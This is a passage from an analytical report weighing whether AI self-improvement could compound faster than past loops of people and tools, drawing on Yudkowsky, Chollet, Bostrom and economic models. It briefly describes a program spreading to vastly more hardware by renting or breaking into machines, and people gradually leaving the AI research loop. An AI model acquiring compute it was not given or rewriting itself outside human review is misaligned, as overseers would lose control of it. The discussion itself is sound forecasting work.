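Yudkowsky agrees that positive feedback is everywhere but denies that this is reassuring. In the MIRI reply, he says that a nuclear weapon is also a positive feedback loop, and its neutrons act much faster than people can think. He calls the mistake "precedented, therefore harmless" and compares it to arguing that we can cope with a supernova because we have coped with hydrogen bombs, which also get their energy by fusing light elements.

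The two men also read the historical record differently. Chollet says that self-improving systems show linear progress in practice. Yudkowsky answers that a graph of world output refutes this, though he mostly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, which he blames on bureaucracy. Both descriptions can be true, since output has grown exponentially while the number of researchers has also grown and each has achieved less. That record is decent evidence that loops of people and their tools have lately run below 1, but it applies to AI only if AI resembles those loops in the ways that matter.

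AlphaGo Zero is Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample to the claim that one system can never get far beyond what a civilisation has achieved. People had built up their knowledge of Go over many centuries, with books, schools and professional teachers, but this version of DeepMind's Go program started from the rules and passed all human players in three days. Yudkowsky sees no reason why a general AI could not do the same with scientific reasoning. One possible reason is that research, unlike Go, has no fixed rules, and a theory may take decades to prove its worth.

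Yudkowsky also mentions a game that Kasparov won over the internet against thousands of people led by four chess masters. He concludes that human brains combine very inefficiently, because they can exchange ideas only through slow speech and text. A single game is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the trouble students had learning from four paper planes at once.

Chollet wrote that our brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast but had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, progress might be only 50 times as fast. He thinks giving today's researchers computers a thousand times as fast would speed them up by a factor of 5 at most. In the production function that economists use for AI research, a thousand times the labour gives between 2 and 266 times the research effort, depending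 on how easily labour can replace experiments. Yudkowsky's factor of 50 therefore assumes that labour can replace experiments fairly easily, and the data are not yet enough to tell whether it can.

What remains is to ask whether AI really does differ from the older loops, and people usually give four reasons for thinking so.

### Tools that carry out reasoning

A page stores an argument, and a computer can work through one. Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, say that writing is static storage of human thoughts, whereas AI can manipulate them and produce new ones. They express this in an equation in which the output of mental work is

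P = A × C^α × K^β × E^γ

Here C is people's mental capacity, K is the knowledge they can reach, E is the effort they put in, A is a constant, and the three exponents sum to 1. Writing and printing increase K, while AI increases C and E.

Suppose the exponents are each one third. Making ten times as much knowledge available then multiplies output by 2.2, while an AI that multiplies both capacity and effort by ten multiplies output by 4.6, because it acts on two of the three inputs. But the equation includes no effect of a higher P on C, K or E, so both gains happen only once. Knowing which inputs AI increases therefore does not tell us whether the gains compound.

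Computers differ less from institutions than from writing, because institutions process information as well as store it. Trading in a market produces prices that no trader could calculate, and courts decide cases by rules that no single judge invented. But institutions need people for every step, whereas a computer can do some steps without them.

Chip design is the best test of this first argument because computers have done some of the reasoning there for half a century, yet the industry's research productivity still fell. Their reasoning was not enough to raise the feedback loop's gain above 1. AI may change the share of the reasoning that machines can do, and the limit on total improvement depends on that share.

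### The brain that does the inventing

Yudkowsky thinks that all earlier tools left the brain's own machinery unchanged. His December 2008 blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* divides the work of getting better at things into five levels. The lowest is a particular problem, such as building a bridge. The second is knowledge, such as how gravity works, and the third is knowledge about how to find knowledge, such as mathematics and the scientific method. The fourth is the brain's machinery, which does the thinking, and the highest is natural selection, which built that machinery.

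On this account, writing, schools and science improved only the lower levels. People used their brains to discover better methods, and the methods helped them discover more, but none of the discoveries improved the brain itself. An AI that understands its own program could improve that program. A person who finds a better method for storing and retrieving memories writes a research paper about it, but such an AI could install the method and think better when it tackles the next problem.

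He predicted from this that a process powerful enough to improve other processes should either halt or explode when turned on itself, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a LessWrong page that summarises the post. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely.

Genewein and colleagues agree about the new route but are far less certain where it leads. They divide the ways AI could improve itself into three kinds and match each to something in human evolution.

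- Genetic improvement changes the design itself, which for people means their DNA and for AI its code and chips.
- Memetic improvement adds things that others can reuse, such as textbooks, proofs and software. AlphaZero belongs here, because its code stayed fixed while it learned from games it had played.
- Cooperative improvement comes from dividing up the work. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food.

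Genes change slowly, so nearly all the gains in recent human history came from culture and cooperation. AI developers can rewrite a design whenever they like, so Genewein and colleagues think changes to the design, the counterpart of genetic change, could matter much more for AI than genetic change has for us. Rewriting a design differs in kind from learning to read, which changes the brain only modestly. That change levels off, and the reader's children don't inherit it.

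A new kind of improvement can still be small. AlphaEvolve worked at the level that Yudkowsky said no earlier tool had reached, and it cut Gemini's training time by 1%. So far, the pace of AI research also hasn't fit his prediction of either a halt or an explosion, since progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he was predicting what happens once a system has taken over its own development, and that people still choose most of the ideas.

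### Workers that can be copied

Kremer's population loop stopped when extra income no longer led to more people who could have ideas. AI could restore the link between income and ideas, because a company that earns more can run more AI workers.

Copies of an AI model could multiply much faster than people ever did. Genewein and colleagues combine three trends. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, and rounded down, these trends increase the effective amount of computing tenfold a year. If all of it went to running copies of one model, the number of copies would double every 3.6 months. World population took 35 years to double at its fastest rate. After ten years at that pace, a company could run ten billion copies for each one it runs today. But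 the growth in spending may not last, and better AI may need much more computing per copy, so the number could be far smaller.

In Kremer's model, population grew until people earned only enough to live on. Similarly, a firm would add AI workers until one more earned only what it cost to run. If something nobody can copy, such as human judgement, took the place of Kremer's land and accounted for a third of the firm's output, the same cube rule would apply. If running costs then fell to a quarter, it would be worth running 64 times as many workers. If the share that nobody can copy were two thirds, the number would still rise eightfold. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a given AI task to fall at least fourfold a year.

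Such a loop would start with a reproduction number near Kremer's 3, but only if the firm could buy all the chips it wanted. If the number of chips is fixed, the loop depends on the uncertain return to software research, and the extra workers may have to wait to run experiments.

Copying an AI model also avoids the burden of knowledge, because a company pays to train the model once and every copy has what it learned. This is where computers differ most clearly from printing, since each reader of a printed book still has to learn what is in it.

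Henrich's model of how groups keep or lose skills can give a rough estimate of the gain from exact copying. In the model, skill changes each generation by s × (ln N + 0.58) − L, where N is the number of learners, s is how much they vary, and L is the loss from imperfect copying. If L is seven times s, a group of a thousand learners gains about 0.49s per generation. Digital copies are exact, so L is zero, and the same group gains 7.49s, about fifteen times as much. Under the model, groups of any size would then keep their skills, including Tasmania's toolmakers.

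But exact copies also vary less, and in this model improvement comes only from variation. If the copies varied a fifteenth as much as people do, the advantage would disappear. Kremer's assumption that each extra person has a separate chance of inventing something may also fail for copies, since a million copies of one model may all have the same idea. Genewein and colleagues call it an open question whether a group of similar models gains anything beyond the sum of its members. They say that groups of AI agents today gain mostly from working in parallel and little from specialising.

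Evans and colleagues are more hopeful about variety. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, simulate arguments between several points of view. Nobody trained them to do this, and when the researchers strengthened this behavior, accuracy on hard problems improved. An agent can also split into copies that work on different parts of a task, then combine the results. Nobody has measured whether this can replace the differences between people who grew up in different places and studied different subjects.

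The argument from copying is the strongest of the four. It explains what the population loop lost and how AI could supply it. It also yields a testable prediction that a laboratory's progress should change with the number of AI workers it runs, even when its staff and experiments stay the same.

### Shorter cycles

A new large AI model comes out every three to six months, while the steps in the technology of writing came centuries apart. By Burtsev's rule, the doubling time of an extra gain is proportional to the length of the cycle. In the table, gains amplify slowly in a loop with a reproduction number of 1.1 and fade in a loop with a reproduction number of 0.9.

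| Length of a cycle | Time to double, at 1.1 | Time to collect nine tenths of the total gain, at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 years (writing) | 5,800 years | 17,500 years |
| 25 years (a human generation) | 180 years | 550 years |
| 2 years (chips) | 15 years | 44 years |
| 5 months (large AI models) | 3 years | 9 years |

Shortening the cycle never moves a loop from the third column to the second. It only makes a fading loop reach its ceiling sooner. In this respect the speed of AI research is a difference of degree. That speed is still useful because it should let us tell the two kinds of loop apart in AI research within a decade or so, which five thousand years of writing have not been enough to do.

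Speed could still raise the reproduction number indirectly. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky points out that our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, while a program could spread to five thousand times as much hardware in minutes. Although the extra hardware would not itself be self-improvement, every later improvement to the program would run on all of it and so contribute more to the next round of research. He compares this to piling up uranium, where each neutron behaves as before but has more atoms to hit. The program would first have to rent the machines or break into them.

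### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds organised so well that together they far outperform any existing system. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer, as people are cleverer than chimpanzees.

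Writing and institutions made people more capable almost entirely by connecting more minds, and left each mind about as fast and as clever as before. Computers could increase the number of connected minds, their speed and their quality. Whether this difference matters depends on whether enough speed or enough minds can replace quality. Bostrom thought that an intelligence superior in any one of these ways could eventually develop the technology to achieve the other two, but that some problems might be beyond any number of ordinary minds.

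Yudkowsky holds the second view strongly. He writes that a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees do not make a human. Likewise, a thousand scientists who have collectively read every paper in a field cannot match one mind that has read them all and can connect what they contain. If he is right, the civilisations that Chollet and Chiang describe have been improving along the weakest of the three lines. The laboratory experiments partly support him, since groups often failed to use their good ideas. But a few thousand ordinary engineers have designed modern processors, which no single human mind could have done.

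Genewein and colleagues accept that running more copies of a system doesn't make any copy smarter, but they find it hard to deny that billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to a superintelligence. Their threshold for superintelligence is outperforming tens of thousands of well-organised experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They fix the date because better tools keep making people more capable. Otherwise, a group could meet any standard by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

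They also consider a stricter test, in which a system working alone must do as well as the same system with help from a large group of people. Chess engines had nearly passed that test by 2017, but chess is only one game, and the test is meant to cover nearly every kind of mental work.

### Whose intelligence grows?

This report has treated the human and the machine as a single system. Some philosophers would say that this only describes how well people and tools perform together, and that no mind has grown. *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, disagrees. In one example, Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. Their conditions are that he always has the notebook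 with him, can easily look things up in it, trusts it automatically, and accepted each entry when he wrote it.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied in 2001, in *The Bounds of Cognition*, that a thing can help a mind without being part of it. The marks in Otto's notebook mean something only because people agree on what they mean, whereas thoughts need no such agreement. Human memory also shows patterns that notebooks lack, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list than of those in the middle. Adams and Aizawa denied that Otto and his notebook form a single thinker of the kind psychologists study, though not that the two work well together.

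The test for self-reinforcing growth gives the same result whichever side is right, because it measures what people and tools achieve together. But the dispute does matter for the claim that earlier tools left the mind unchanged. If Clark and Chalmers are right, writing enlarged the minds that went on to invent printing, and the part that stayed unchanged is smaller than Yudkowsky thinks, because it is only the brain and not the whole mind. If Adams and Aizawa are right, people acquired better tools but their minds stayed the same. Engelbart took a position between the two, crediting the gain in intelligence to the whole system rather than to the person. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, similarly distinguish intelligence, which belongs to an individual, from "techne", a general ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology.

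Recent AI is a poor fit for Otto's case. The programmers in METR's first trial rejected most of their assistant's suggestions, so they did not trust it automatically, and it was more like a colleague than a notebook. An agent that works alone for a day is even less like Otto's notebook, which does nothing when he puts it down. As agents take over more of the work, the human-machine system can keep becoming more capable while the person's part in it shrinks, which makes it less clear that "augmentation" is the right word.

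### Where a difference of degree is enough

Growth can be exponential without being explosive. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, which will never make its owner suddenly rich. But the rate can matter as much as the type of growth. Over a forty-year working life, an economy that grows by 3% a year becomes about 3.3 times as large, while one that grows by 30% a year becomes about 36,000 times as large. Both grow exponentially, but anyone who lived through the second would call it an explosion.

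A feedback loop just below the threshold for self-reinforcing growth, a reproduction number of 1, can also speed up progress greatly. In the model Cunningham and colleagues use, a laboratory with a growing budget and a reproduction number of 0.95 would progress twenty times as fast as it would without AI's help. Few people inside the laboratory could tell 0.95 from 1.05 until the budget stopped growing, when progress would slow at 0.95 but not at 1.05. Governments and competitors would have to cope with much the same flood of results in either case.

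The clearest example is people gradually leaving the loop. Tyler expects no sudden jump when this happens, because programs will already be writing most of the code and people will only review it, at longer and longer intervals. By Amdahl's law, though, a slow withdrawal can have a very large effect. When people's share of each cycle falls from a tenth to a hundredth, the maximum speed-up rises from ten times to a hundred times. A company that halved the human share every year would double that maximum every year, though no single change would look dramatic.

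When the human share reaches zero, that limit disappears. The remaining limits are physical, such as the number of chips available for experiments and the three months or more it takes to manufacture a new chip.
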